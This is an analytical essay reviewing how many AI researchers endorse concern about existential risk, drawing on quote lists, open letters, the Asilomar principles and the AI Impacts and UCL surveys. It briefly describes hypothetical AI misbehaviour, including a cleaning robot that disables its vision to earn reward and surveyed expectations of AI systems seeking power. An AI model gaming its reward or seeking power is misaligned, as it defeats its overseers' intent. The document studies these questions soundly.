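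Several of these remarks miss Bostrom and Muehlhauser's argument. Ng, as quoted by Naam, said that most people he talked to did not think the field was on the path to sentience or consciousness, but the argument doesn't depend on either. Etzioni's point is better because it resembles Karnofsky's distinction between tools and agents, though in the quotation he does not address whether companies would be content with systems that never act on their own.

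Researchers also had professional reasons to dislike the publicity. LeCun had written in 2013 that hype had killed AI four times in five decades. In Popular Science's *Why Artificial Intelligence Will Not Obliterate Humanity* (2015), Bengio said that talk of extreme danger might put off investors and students, and that "crazy people" who believed it might target researchers like him. These reasons don't show that the researchers were wrong about the risk, but because of them, a researcher asked about Musk's remark about summoning a demon might have answered differently if asked about research priorities.

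### Alexander's list

Scott Alexander wrote *AI Researchers On AI Risk* in May 2015 in reply to Naam's article and the ones before it. He accused them of citing the same few sceptics every time, and he selected ten living researchers, plus Turing and Good, in response. Researchers could qualify for his list by believing in a near-term singularity or by fearing extreme risk, so the entries do not all support the same claim.

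The table below applies the three grades of endorsement to nine of the ten researchers, based on the words Alexander quoted. For the tenth, Murray Shanahan of Imperial College London, Alexander had only a publisher's description of a forthcoming book.

| Researcher | Position in Alexander's quotations | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Stuart Russell | Machines with the wrong values could cause "species-ending problems"; control should become central to the field | First |
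| David McAllester | Nobody can predict when human-level AI will come, so it is prudent to consider how to make it friendly | First |
| Shane Legg | Careful preparation might avert disaster | First |
| Steve Omohundro | People must develop a science of designing machines' goals | First |
| Richard Sutton | AIs will not be under human control, and society needs legal and political mechanisms so that this works out well | Arguably second |
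| Jürgen Schmidhuber | Russell's concerns "seem reasonable" | Doubtful |
| Andrew Davison | Scientists and the public should be talking about superhuman AI | Doubtful |
| Marcus Hutter | Competing AI agents may make an individual life worth less | None |
| Hans Moravec | Robots will be humanity's heirs, and this is welcome | None |

Sutton, who co-wrote the most widely used textbook on reinforcement learning, is the hardest to classify. He wanted society to prepare, and he warned that "if we make superintelligent slaves, then we will have superintelligent adversaries". But he also called it inevitable that conventional humans would become less important, and early advocates would regard much of what he was preparing for as the disaster they wanted to prevent. McAllester, a professor in Chicago, believed that the early stages of general AI would be safe and a good place to test ideas, which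 is close to what Karnofsky had told SI. Neither he nor anyone else on the list asked the field to slow down.

The list was still enough to refute the claim. It included four researchers who clearly wanted the risk studied, among them a co-founder of DeepMind and the co-author of the standard textbook, and at least one of the four must count as "genuine". Russell also reported that senior colleagues who had never expressed concern in public were privately telling him the field should take the issue very seriously, but this is hearsay about people he did not name.

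Alexander's more surprising claim was that the two sides hardly disagreed. In his account, both thought that a couple of bright people should start on the early parts of the problem and that nobody should panic or ban research. His best evidence came from LeCun, who had said, when asked to clarify his view, that even if an AI uprising was very unlikely and very far off, "we still need to think about it, design precautionary measures". Eric Horvitz, a research director at Microsoft whom headlines presented as another sceptic, said that a small chance of such scenarios justified some investment of time and effort. Those statements qualify both LeCun and Horvitz for the first grade, while Moravec, who is on the list of believers, does not qualify for any.

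Two days later, Krakovna (2015), in *What AI Researchers Say About Risks from AI*, relayed the message that hype is bad and research into potential risks is good. Most people in the dispute could have agreed with that, but they agreed much less about how much work there should be. On his blog, Slate Star Codex, Alexander later discussed a 2016 survey in which 63% of AI researchers rated work on the problem as less valuable, at that time, than work on other problems in the field. That result is compatible with having a few people work on the problem, but not with the second grade. Alexander admitted in 2015 that there were "very serious differences of opinion" about how quickly to act. He thought these depended mainly on whether AI might improve so suddenly that nobody would have time to prepare once it began.

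A reader commenting as Harald K found a different weakness, comparing Alexander's experts to astrophysicists who believe in life on Mars, since people who are optimistic about such things are more likely to enter the field. Alexander said he would accept that complaint from anyone who did not also dismiss Hawking and Musk as ignorant outsiders, because the two rules together left nobody to trust. That reply works against an inconsistent critic. But another commenter pointed out that insiders can be biased and outsiders ignorant at the same time, and a list of experts cannot correct for either problem.

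### Two statements with room for sceptics

Many of the people on both sides had signed the same letter some months before Alexander wrote. The Future of Life Institute, a Boston non-profit founded in 2014, had invited about 70 researchers to a conference in San Juan. According to the institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015), the meeting ran from 2 to 5 January 2015, with no journalists and a rule against repeating what anyone said without permission. Tallinn helped to pay for it. Most of the programme dealt with jobs, law and how people might build human-level AI. One afternoon session, "Intelligence explosion: science or fiction?", had talks by Bostrom, Tallinn, Musk and Bart Selman, a Cornell computer scientist, and a panel that included Legg and Yudkowsky. Yudkowsky, whose subject had hardly any academic audience ten years earlier, was now discussing it in front of the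 president of AAAI, the field's main scientific society.

The organisers published their open letter within days. In the Future of Life Institute's *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), the signatories recommended more research to ensure that increasingly capable AI systems are robust and beneficial, by which they meant that "our AI systems must do what we want them to do". The letter did not mention extinction, superintelligence or loss of control, and its strongest warning was of "potential pitfalls". Only the attached list of research topics had a section on fears of superintelligence.

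The letter had just over 70 first signatories, according to *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015) from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge. More than 8,000 people eventually signed. They included LeCun, Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, the three best-known figures in deep learning, as well as Etzioni, Bostrom, Muehlhauser and Yudkowsky. The reprint in the journal *AI Magazine* named ten authors (Russell, Dietterich and colleagues, 2015). Two of them were George and Phoenix of Vicarious, whom *Popular Science* had quoted to show that AI researchers knew better than Gates.

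Researchers who feared extinction and those who only wanted fewer software failures could both endorse every sentence of the letter. Selman, another of the ten, gave his own reading of it in Popular Science's *An Open Letter To Everyone Tricked Into Fearing Artificial Intelligence* (2015). He wanted to calm the public and draw attention to nearer problems, such as a mortgage company's program that digs too far into an applicant's private data. He said superintelligence was something one could worry about, but "it's not that big of a worry for us", and it was a job for "a few people". The magazine's writer added that extremely concerned researchers were an extreme minority, which may have been true, but he had no count to support it.

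The letter is therefore poor evidence of endorsement as defined here. A signature shows that a person thought research on making AI do what people want was timely, but not that they thought AI might end humanity. Selman's remarks suggest that at least one author had other concerns. The letter did help the early advocates in practice, because after January 2015 a researcher could say that safety was part of AI without sounding like a crank.

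Two years later the same institute sought a stronger statement at a conference in Asilomar, California, on 5 to 8 January 2017. More than 100 people discussed a list of principles that the organisers had drawn from existing reports and revised after surveying the guests. According to the Future of Life Institute's *A Principled AI Discussion in Asilomar* (2017), small groups then proposed changes and competing versions, and the organisers polled everyone present, keeping only wording that at least 90% of participants supported. The final list had 23 principles, on matters from privacy to an arms race in autonomous weapons. According to the *Asilomar Conference on Beneficial AI*, 1,797 researchers in AI and robotics later signed them, along with 3,923 other people.

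The Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017) referred to extinction, at least by implication. Principle 21 states that risks from AI, "especially catastrophic or existential risks", must receive planning and mitigation "commensurate with their expected impact". Expected impact means the size of a harm multiplied by its probability. The principle therefore commits someone who puts the probability of extinction at 10% to an enormous effort, but someone who puts it at practically zero could sign just as honestly, because it would commit them to almost none.

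Principle 19 is a warning against strong assumptions about how capable AI could eventually become, given the lack of consensus. Dan Weld, a computer scientist at the University of Washington who signed the principles, told the institute that of course he agreed, since a scientist should not make unjustified assumptions. But he disliked what he took to be a hint that superhuman AI was close. He called that worry a distraction, and was much more concerned about lost jobs and terrorists using AI. His signature shows support for the wording, but treating it as an endorsement of AI risk would nearly reverse his view.

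A rule requiring 90% support tends to produce sentences like this, because any clause that takes a position on probability loses too many votes. None of the principles called for slower development, though one said that teams should cooperate so that competition would not lead them to cut corners on safety.

### Money and an ordinary research agenda

Musk gave the Future of Life Institute $10 million soon after the Puerto Rico meeting. In July 2015, Tegmark announced the first grants in *And the winners are…* (2015). The institute had chosen 37 teams from almost 300 proposals, and they would share about $7 million over three years. Open Philanthropy, a funder that GiveWell had helped to create, contributed $1,186,000 of that total. These sums were large for the field. MIRI and the Future of Humanity Institute were each operating on about $1 million a year, according to GiveWell's *Potential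 risks from advanced artificial intelligence* (2015).

One of the recipients was Tom Dietterich, then AAAI's president. The almost 300 applications suggest that plenty of academics would work on making AI beneficial if someone funded them, and that few now thought the topic would ruin their careers. We can't infer from them what the applicants believed, because some may have applied mainly for the money, and the call covered law, policy and economics as well as computer science.

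*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* did more than any other work to make the subject respectable among people who build learning systems. Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and four co-authors from Google, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley published it in June 2016. Amodei had listened in on Karnofsky's call with Tallinn five years earlier, and two of his co-authors, Jacob Steinhardt and Paul Christiano, had been in Puerto Rico. The paper is about accidents, meaning harmful behaviour that nobody intended, and explains most of them with an imaginary cleaning robot.

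The robot learns from reward, a number its designers give it for doing well. If they reward it only for moving a box, it may knock over a vase on the way, because breaking the vase doesn't lower its reward. If they reward it for seeing no mess, it may turn off its vision. Its owner cannot check every job, so it has to learn properly from occasional feedback. It must also try new things without doing something dangerous, such as putting a wet mop into an electrical socket. Finally, habits it learned in an office may be dangerous on a factory floor, so it should notice when it is somewhere unfamiliar. Machine learning researchers already had names for problems related to all five, and could run experiments on them with existing systems.

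The first two are recognisable as kitchen-scale versions of Wiener's bottle factory and Bostrom's paperclip maximiser. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" said that people could discuss accidents usefully without invoking extreme scenarios, and that invoking them could make the discussion vague. This approach solved much of the problem Karnofsky had raised in 2012, that work on AI risk offered almost no feedback. It also made endorsement harder to measure. From 2016 on, someone could spend a career on AI safety without having any opinion about extinction, so counting safety papers or the people who wrote them would not show how many AI researchers shared the early advocates' fear.

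### Etzioni's poll

Etzioni thought the way to settle the matter was to ask. In March 2016 AAAI sent an anonymous survey on his behalf to 193 of its Fellows, an honour for people who have contributed to the field over many years. AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey* gives the details. There was one question. It repeated Bostrom's definition of superintelligence, an intellect far beyond the best human brains in practically every field, and then asked, "When do you think we will achieve Superintelligence?" Eighty Fellows replied, or 41%:

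| Answer | Share of replies |
|---|---|
| In the next 10 years | 0% |
| In the next 10 to 25 years | 7.5% |
| In more than 25 years | 67.5% |
| Never | 25% |

Etzioni published the results in *MIT Technology Review* that September, under the headline "No, Experts Don't Think Superintelligent AI is a Threat to Humanity". He reasoned that 25 years is beyond the foreseeable horizon, so the 92.5% who chose the last two answers did not see a threat.

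Russell was one of those who had answered "more than 25 years," and Etzioni had counted him among the unconcerned. He and Allan Dafoe, a political scientist at Yale, replied in *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*, published in MIT Technology Review. They pointed out that Etzioni had asked only when superintelligence would arrive and had inferred from the answers whether respondents thought it threatened humanity. The same figures would have supported the headline that 75% of experts think superintelligent AI is inevitable. Bostrom expected superintelligence later than most surveyed experts did, and had written that his argument did not depend on an imminent breakthrough. Russell and Dafoe said that by Etzioni's reasoning, people should also ignore the catastrophic risks of climate change.

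Dafoe and Russell added that Bostrom had asked highly cited researchers the missing question. They wrote that more than half of those who replied gave at least a 15% chance that human-level AI would turn out "on balance bad" or "extremely bad". This supports their case less than it seems to, because a result can be bad on balance without killing anyone. Their stronger example was Ernest Rutherford, the physicist who dismissed the prospect of atomic energy as "moonshine" on 11 September 1933, less than 24 hours before Leo Szilard conceived of the nuclear chain reaction. This one mistake does not show that superintelligence is near, but it does show that an expert's "not in the foreseeable future" may be weak evidence.

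Etzioni's response of 2 November was short and mostly conciliatory. He apologised for having quoted an anonymous Fellow who compared Bostrom to Donald Trump. He said that all three wanted claims about risk to rest on data, that his article had offered unique data, and that the media had misrepresented Bostrom's work. He did not defend inferring a lack of concern from a late predicted date, and said of the remaining differences that "time will tell".

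Dafoe and Russell were right on that step, and the poll cannot support Etzioni's headline. It does give a rough minimum for the share of respondents who did not believe in this particular danger. The 20 Fellows who answered "never", a quarter of those who replied, had rejected the first premise of the argument, so they could hardly have feared its conclusion. The other 60 could have held any view of the danger, and 113 Fellows did not reply.

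### What a list of names is evidence of

Both sides had been collecting names for two years, and the names overlapped. LeCun, whom the sceptics most liked to cite, had signed the 2015 letter and had told an interviewer that people should design precautions. Etzioni had signed the letter too. Horvitz, whom headlines presented as reassuring, was one of its ten authors. Whether such people were listed as worried or unworried depended a good deal on which of their statements the compiler chose.

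An economist writing on Econlib drew a gloomier conclusion. He wrote that economists can fill long lists on either side of the minimum wage debate because they do not know enough to settle it, and that if the same was true of AI, he was very worried. But long lists on both sides do not necessarily show that experts know too little to settle a question, because in a field of many thousands anyone can fill two lists even if 95% of its members agree.

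A list of worried researchers can disprove the claim that no serious researcher is worried, since one good counterexample is enough, and by 2015 there were several. It can also show that these researchers had heard the objections and knew the technology, but not whether Russell spoke for half of his colleagues or for one in fifty. Katja Grace, who ran the survey project AI Impacts, described this problem in *AI hopes and fears in numbers* when she released new figures in June 2017. She wrote that a good collection of quotes showed that worry about AI was no longer a fringe view, but that she could not see how opinion was distributed without knowing how many names there were in total, or which opinions got into print. Her own survey had answers from 355 machine learning researchers, and nearly four times as many had not replied.

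## Repeated surveys of published AI researchers

Before Katja Grace's surveys, the philosophers Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom sent a short questionnaire to four groups in 2012 and 2013: attendees of a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI, attendees of a conference on artificial general intelligence, members of the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence, and the 100 most-cited authors in the field. Of the 549 people invited, 170 (31%) replied. Müller and Bostrom asked them to suppose that machines would one day carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical person, and then to assign probabilities totaling 100% to five long-run outcomes for humanity. The worst was "extremely bad (existential catastrophe)".

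The theorists were much more worried than the most-cited researchers. The average probability given to existential catastrophe was 24% in the general intelligence group and 18% in the philosophy and theory group, compared with 8% among the most-cited authors and 6% among the Greek researchers. The average over all respondents was 18%, but this is a poor guide to the field's views because the two conference groups supplied 115 of the 170 replies, and people who attend a conference on general intelligence mostly think it is possible and important. The 8% figure is better evidence because those authors were not selected for their interest in the subject, but only 29 of the 100 answered.

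### Who answered AI Impacts

AI Impacts, Grace's project, tried to avoid choosing the experts itself. For each round of its Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), it wrote to every author it could reach who had published at certain leading venues in the previous year. The 2016 and 2022 rounds covered two machine learning conferences, NeurIPS and ICML. The 2023 and 2024 rounds added three more conferences and a journal. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2025), by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, found that authors from the added venues held much the same opinions as the others. This selection rule gives a student with one accepted paper the same weight as a famous professor and excludes engineers whose companies have stopped publishing.

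The questions stayed almost identical between 2016 and 2023, according to AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), so the answers can be compared over time. But the response rate fell from 21% in 2016 to 17% in 2022, 15% in 2023 and 10% in 2024. A reader named lilly described a possible bias in a comment on Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024), a forum post about the third round. Many AI researchers are not very concerned about AI risk, lilly wrote, so they may never have opened the survey, and they would probably have answered it differently.

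Grace replied to this and other criticisms in AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methods. She cited an analysis of 199 surveys in which the median response rate was 26% and the expected rate for surveys sent to more than 20,000 people was about 10%. A similar survey led from University College London had a 4% response rate. These figures show that ESPAI's response rate is ordinary, but a survey with an ordinary response rate can still have a large bias.

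Grace's evidence about how people came to answer is more useful. The 2023 invitation described the topic as "the future of AI progress" and didn't mention risk. AI Impacts also paid respondents, typically $50, which gave people with no interest in the subject a reason to take part. About 95% of those who answered at least one question finished the survey, so hardly anyone quit on reaching the questions about extinction. In 2022 Grace sent invitations under different names and logos, including those of Oxford and MIRI, and some with no organisation at all. The logos made no clear difference to the response rate, though she says this was not a careful experiment.

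In 2023 only about 10% of respondents said they were particularly interested in the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. Grace also looked separately at those who had given the subject little or very little thought. Their median probability of extinction or severe disempowerment was 5%, the same as for the whole sample. This rules out the theory that the 5% came from a disproportionate number of committed worriers taking the survey. It doesn't fully answer lilly, because someone who finds the subject silly might delete the email without taking the survey. Grace accepts that some people refuse because of their opinions, and a tiny informal poll suggested that they might make up 10% of those who don't reply.

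Other differences between respondents and non-respondents bias the results in opposite directions. Women were about two thirds as likely as the average person to respond and expected less extreme outcomes. People whose first degree was from Asia were also less likely to respond but gave higher probabilities of disaster.

In 2023, roughly 1,200 respondents put at least a 10% chance on extinction or severe disempowerment. Even if every non-respondent would have put it at zero, those 1,200 would still be about 6% of everyone invited. That would be a small minority, but far too many published researchers to support the 2015 claim in *Popular Science* that "genuine" ones were not worried. The share of the whole field that agrees with them could be anywhere from about 6% to a majority, depending on how much weight one gives to Grace's checks, which make an enormous response bias unlikely.

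### Two ways of asking about disaster

ESPAI asks about the worst outcomes in two ways, and press reports often mix them up. In the older question, respondents assume that high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) will exist at some point and divide 100% among five kinds of long-run impact on humanity, the last of which is "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)".

In 2022 AI Impacts added a question that doesn't assume HLMI. In the general version, respondents estimate how likely it is that future AI advances will cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe" disempowerment. A second version covers only disasters of this kind caused by "human inability to control future advanced AI systems". A third, added in 2023, limits the general question to "within the next 100 years". Each respondent gets one of the three versions at random.

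The table separates the two kinds and, except where marked, gives only the general version of the newer question. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) recalculated the 2023 mean of 16.2% from the survey data to compare researchers with chatbots. The 2024 figures come from Portfolio, a Hungarian financial news site.

| Round | Invited | Replies | Risk question | Median | Mean | Share giving at least 10% | Share wanting more priority for safety research |
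|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 1,634 | 352 | Extremely bad outcome, assuming HLMI | 5% | — | — | 49% |
| 2022 | 4,271 | 738 | Extremely bad outcome, assuming HLMI | 5% | 14% | 48% | 68% |
| 2022 | same | same | Extinction or severe disempowerment | 5% | — | — | same |
| 2023 | about 20,000 | 2,778 | Extremely bad outcome, assuming HLMI | 5% | 9% | 38% | 70% |
| 2023 | same | same | Extinction or severe disempowerment | 5% | 16.2% | 47% | same |
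| 2024 | 19,874 | 2,052, of which 1,580 counted | Extinction or severe disempowerment | 10% | 18.3% | 51% (all three versions) | 72% |

Some researchers objected to the questions. Tom Dietterich, the former AAAI president, told *Scientific American* in January 2024 that he had declined to take part. He thought many of the questions were written from the viewpoint of people who already feared existential risk. Tim van Erven, a machine learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part and regretted it. He complained that the survey focused on human extinction without specifying how it would happen.

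Grace's *FAQ* answers part of Dietterich's complaint. In 2023, half of the respondents saw questions about everyday harms, such as misinformation and inequality, before any mention of extinction. Grace also argues that people had often claimed nobody in AI was worried about existential risk, and someone had to ask to find out whether that was true. That is a good reason to ask, but Dietterich is right that asking has an effect. A researcher who has never considered extinction may write down 5% because the survey requires a number, so the answer does not show that the researcher was already thinking about the danger.

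As for van Erven's objection, one version of the question does name a mechanism, loss of control, and the answers to it were no lower than those to the other versions. Its median in 2023 was 10%, and 51% of those who got it gave at least 10%, against 47% for the general version. This supports Grace against van Erven, but the answers seem inconsistent, because extinction through loss of control is one kind of extinction caused by AI and so can't be more likely than the general case. The gap between 47% and 51% is small enough to be chance, but consistent respondents should have given lower answers to the narrower question. In 2022 the medians were also 5% for the general version and 10% for the narrower one.

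The means are similarly hard to reconcile. In 2023 respondents gave an extremely bad outcome a mean probability of 9%, then on a later page gave extinction or severe disempowerment a mean of 16.2%. Most people would count the second outcome as an example of the first, so its probability should be no higher. The first question made respondents divide 100% among five outcomes, which may have lowered its mean. A few respondents may also think, as Moravec did, that machines replacing humanity would not be bad. Grace and colleagues call the answers to the different questions mostly consistent, which is fair for the medians but overstates how well the means agree.

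AI Impacts concedes that it is unclear which disasters respondents had in mind. Some wrote about outcomes other than extinction in their comments, and Grace suspects that literal extinction accounts for only a small part of the total. A headline saying that AI researchers see a 5% chance of human extinction therefore goes beyond their answers.

### Opinion from 2016 to 2023

AI Impacts asked only one question about disaster in all of its first three surveys. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), which covers the 2016 survey, reported a median probability of 5% for an extremely bad outcome, and the median was 5% again in 2022 and 2023. The median for an extremely good outcome fell from 20% in 2016 to 10% in both later surveys.

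Between 2022 and 2023, the mean probability respondents gave to an extremely bad outcome fell from 14% to 9%, and the share giving at least 10% fell from 48% to 38%. Both figures fell even though ChatGPT had come out between the two rounds, well-known researchers had signed public warnings, and respondents had begun to expect HLMI much sooner. In 2019, another group surveyed authors from the same two conferences, and 524 of the 2,652 people invited took part. According to Grace and colleagues, those respondents gave a median probability of 2% to an extremely bad outcome.

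Support for safety research rose much more clearly. In 2016, 49% of the 167 people asked thought society should prioritize it more than it did, and by 2022 the figure was 68%. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), which puts the 2016 figure at 47%, reports that support had already reached 68% in the 2019 survey. The 2021 paper described AI safety broadly, as work to make systems more robust, more trustworthy and better at doing what their operators intend, so the comparison is rough. If the comparison holds, most of the increase came in the three years after "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", before chatbots impressed the public, and among people who thought disaster less likely than the 2016 respondents had.

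The surveys also asked when HLMI would arrive. Researchers' combined forecasts gave it a 50% chance of arriving by 2061 in the 2016 survey, by 2060 in the 2022 survey, and by 2047 in the 2023 survey, though individual answers ranged widely. The blogger thezvi, in *AI Impacts Survey*, pointed out that the definition of HLMI sets a very high bar, since it requires machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people.

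Critics have a strong case against treating these dates as forecasts. AI Impacts asked a different group of respondents when machines would be able to do every occupation, and the 2023 answer was 2116, about 69 years after HLMI. Since occupations are made up of tasks, machines that can do every task should be able to do every job, or nearly every job. Grace and colleagues say they don't know what causes the gap. Only the HLMI question included the assumption that science would continue without major disruption. The other group first had to consider particular jobs, including surgeon and truck driver, and to name one that would be among the last to be automated. Thinking about specific jobs may make automation seem harder.

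Another change of wording had a large effect. In 2023, respondents asked to name the year in which HLMI would become 50% likely gave answers about 17 years away, while those asked to give probabilities for fixed years implied a date 34 years away. Grace rightly lists inconsistency first among the survey's serious weaknesses. The comparison between rounds is more reliable than any single date because the wording stayed the same. Both the HLMI and full-automation dates moved earlier between 2022 and 2023. The trend is less clear over the longer period, since the 2016 date for full automation, 2136, was earlier than the 2022 one.

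### The 2024 round

AI Impacts ran the fourth round in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. According to the project's website, this was the largest survey of AI researchers at the time, although the site also lists 2,778 respondents for the year before.

According to Portfolio, AI Impacts sent invitations to 19,874 email addresses of people who had published at the six venues in 2023, and 2,052 replied. It then removed those it had invited by mistake, which left 1,580. On the general question, the median probability of extinction or severe disempowerment was 10%, up from 5% the year before, and the mean was 18.3%. Across the three versions combined, 1,489 people answered and the mean was 18.2%. Of them, 51% gave at least 10% and 26% gave at least 25%.

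The forecast date for HLMI moved earlier again, to 2042. The date for automating every occupation moved to 2098, which narrowed the gap between the two to 56 years.

When asked about harms over the next thirty years, researchers worried less about AI escaping control than about several other problems. Of the respondents, 83% said the spread of false information, for example through fake videos, deserved substantial or extreme concern, and 77% said the same of large-scale manipulation of public opinion. Between 69% and 72% were as concerned about dangerous groups making tools such as engineered viruses, authoritarian governments controlling their populations, and inequality. Fewer were as concerned about the two scenarios closest to AI risk, in which powerful AI systems have the wrong goals (46%) or cause a catastrophe (43%).

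AI Impacts says its survey probably underrepresents researchers at the frontier companies, the few firms that build the most capable systems, because those firms publish less and less at the venues from which it draws names. This matters because these researchers see new systems months before anyone else does. The direction of the bias is unclear, since some people joined these companies because they feared AI, while others hold shares whose value depends on its success. If the companies keep withdrawing from these venues, part of any change in results between rounds may come from a change in who is surveyed.

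The answers were about 21 months old when AI Impacts published them. They show what conference authors thought at the end of 2024, before any of the AI systems of 2025 and 2026 were released.

### How a median doubles

A median can double when very few people change their minds, so a rise from 5% to 10% doesn't necessarily mean that researchers became twice as worried. The median is the middle answer when all the answers are put in order, or the midpoint of the two middle answers if the number of answers is even. Suppose 100 people reply, and 51 of them say 5% while 49 say 10%. The 50th and 51st answers are both 5%, so the median is 5%. If two people move from 5% to 10%, the 50th and 51st answers are both 10%, and so is the median.

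The other measures barely change. In this example, the mean rises from 7.45% to 7.55%, and the share of respondents giving at least 10% rises from 49% to 51%.

Between 2023 and 2024, a small shift in answers moved the median to 10%. People tend to choose round numbers, so many answered 5% or 10% and few answered in between. In 2023, 47% of those who got the general question had already answered at least 10%, so another 3% or so of respondents doing the same was enough to move the median.

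Changes in the mean and in the share of respondents giving at least 10% are a better guide to how far opinion moved. The mean rose by 2.1 percentage points, or about an eighth. If half of the 2024 respondents got the general question, as in 2023, random variation in who replied would typically shift the difference by about one point, so the rise is suggestive but not decisive. Combining the three versions of the question in both years gives a fair comparison of the share, which rose from about 47% to 51%. That rise is harder to attribute to chance, though a change in the mix of respondents could still explain it.

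The 2024 respondents were somewhat more worried than those of 2023, but not nearly twice as worried. The new median is also fragile, because removing a few dozen of the more worried people from the 1,489 who answered one of the three versions would bring it back below 10%. Grace's check on people who had barely considered the subject supported the old figure of 5%, but it does not show that the new one would pass the same check.

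Some critics doubt even the 5%, because people unused to probabilities might write a round number like 5% when they mean something closer to one in a million. AI Impacts acknowledges an experiment in which Ezra Karger and colleagues told one group of people about some rare events, such as the 1 in 300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and asked for answers in the form "1 in X". That group gave probabilities of extinction nearly a million times lower than people who got the usual question.

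Grace replies that someone who thinks the chance is tiny and wants to give a whole number would write 0% or 1%. She adds that the many answers well above 5% can't all mean "almost never". In the 2023 data that Kauk used, the middle 90% of answers to the general question ran from 0% to 70%. Grace's two arguments are persuasive against the idea that the true median is one in a million, but less so against the milder claim that respondents who would settle on 1% after an hour's thought write 5% when they answer in a few seconds.

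She also notes that people who had thought a lot about the subject gave probabilities similar to or somewhat higher than those of people who had not. If careful thought revealed that the danger was tiny, their probabilities should have been lower. But people who start out worried have more reason to keep thinking about the subject, which weakens this evidence. Karger's finding is a single result, and it doesn't show which form of the question better measures what people believe.

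Grace calls the numbers rough estimates from people who know the technology, to be followed by more serious analysis, and does not defend them as forecasts. She thinks it is better to use such guesses openly than to base policy on unstated ones. On that reading, both 5% and 10% mean that a typical respondent thinks the danger is too large to ignore.

### What the respondents wanted done

Anonymous answers show roughly how many researchers would support each of the three grades, though they are not on-record endorsements by named people. The first grade, that AI risk deserves research, has the most support. In 2024, 72% said society should give safety research more or much more priority, compared with 70% in 2023. The question covered any research aimed mainly at reducing the risks of AI, so some of the 72% may have been thinking of bias or misuse.

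Questions about Russell's argument come closer to the early advocates' case. Respondents read a summary of his warning that with advanced AI "you get exactly what you ask for, not what you want". In 2023, 54% called this a very important problem or one of the most important in the field, and 57% thought it harder than other problems in AI. Respondents did not generally think it more valuable to work on now than other problems, though ratings of its importance, difficulty and current value had all risen since 2016.

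They were also unsure about particular steps in the argument. In 2023 the median respondent gave about even odds that Good's idea of an intelligence explosion was broadly correct. AI Impacts also asked how likely some leading AI systems were to have each of eleven traits by 2043. The only trait with a median below even odds was taking actions to gain power, the behaviour Omohundro predicted.

In the 2023 survey, 55% of those asked said that people's concerns about future risks from AI were due largely or almost entirely to misunderstandings of AI research, yet nearly half of the survey's respondents put the chance of extinction or severe disempowerment at 10% or more. A researcher can hold both views by thinking that the public worries about the wrong things, or worries for bad reasons about a danger that exists. Many of those who gave at least 10% would probably not have recognised their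 own views in the newspaper stories about Hawking and Musk.

Researchers are divided on the third grade, that the risk justifies slowing development. AI Impacts asked what rate of progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future. In 2023, 35% chose a slower rate than the current one and 39% chose a faster one. In 2024, 34% chose slower, 34% chose faster, and 29% chose the current rate. The share choosing "much slower" rose from 5% to 9%, but the total share choosing a slower rate did not grow.

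## Surveys and interviews that ask in other ways

AI Impacts asked researchers how likely a disaster was, so every respondent had to consider extinction and give a probability. A team at University College London (UCL) that studies science and technology thought this was a poor way to learn what researchers believe. In the summer of 2024, it ran a larger survey that let respondents decide for themselves which dangers to mention.

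### What worries researchers most

*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) drew its sample from 43,325 papers on AI, machine learning, computer vision and language posted to an online repository between January 2020 and February 2024. The team emailed 99,516 of the 165,226 authors, chosen at random, and kept the survey open from 20 June to 22 July 2024. Participants were not paid. The reported response rate of 7.6% counts everyone who started the survey, but the team used answers from only 4,260 people, or 4.3% of those invited. These respondents are a broader group than AI Impacts' because some were social scientists who study AI or scientists in other fields who apply it, though three quarters said their jobs mostly involved AI.

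One open-ended question was "What one thing most worries you about AI?" The team sorted the 3,718 answers by hand into 51 categories and put some answers into two or three. Deliberate harmful use was the most common worry (10.6%), followed by careless or inappropriate use (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and lost jobs (7.1%). Existential risk, which the team defined as catastrophic or irreversible harm from advanced AI, came up less often (3.4%) than hype.

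That 3.4% is a narrow count, since it leaves out the 4.0% of answers sorted under "alignment and control". Smaller categories for advanced AI, safety and disempowerment also contain answers that an early advocate might recognise as the same concern. If no answer fell into two of these five categories, they add up to 12%, so the share of respondents whose main worry was something like AI risk lies between about 3% and 12%. Karanam, who did most of the sorting, acknowledges in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that it involved subjective judgement. She also found that the 3% figure was about the same in universities and in industry.

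The UCL figure is a share of people and AI Impacts' median of 10% is a probability, so both can be true. Someone who thinks her house has a 10% chance of flooding in the next fifty years, and whose roof is leaking now, will name the roof if you ask what worries her most about the house, but she may still want flood insurance. Similarly, far more of AI Impacts' own respondents in 2024 were seriously concerned about false information than about AI with the wrong goals.

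People on both sides have read too much into these numbers. In TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026), Aaron Scher of MIRI describes the median as "something like a 10% chance that this technology kills us all", although the question also covered permanent disempowerment. Karanam answers the question in her title with "Our survey suggests not", but respondents could name only one worry. Asking about severity changes the order again. According to MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, experts thought the most severe harms of the next five years would probably come from dangerous capabilities, competitive dynamics, weapons and cyberattacks, centralised power and false information.

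### The case against asking for probabilities

O'Donovan and colleagues object that AI Impacts, by asking for forecasts, treats researchers as though they had special knowledge of the future, when sociologists have found that the people closest to a technology are often the least certain about it. They add that this approach leaves no room for someone who would describe the danger differently, and they note that AI Impacts focuses on existential risk. They think the resulting numbers hide how varied and uncertain researchers' views are.

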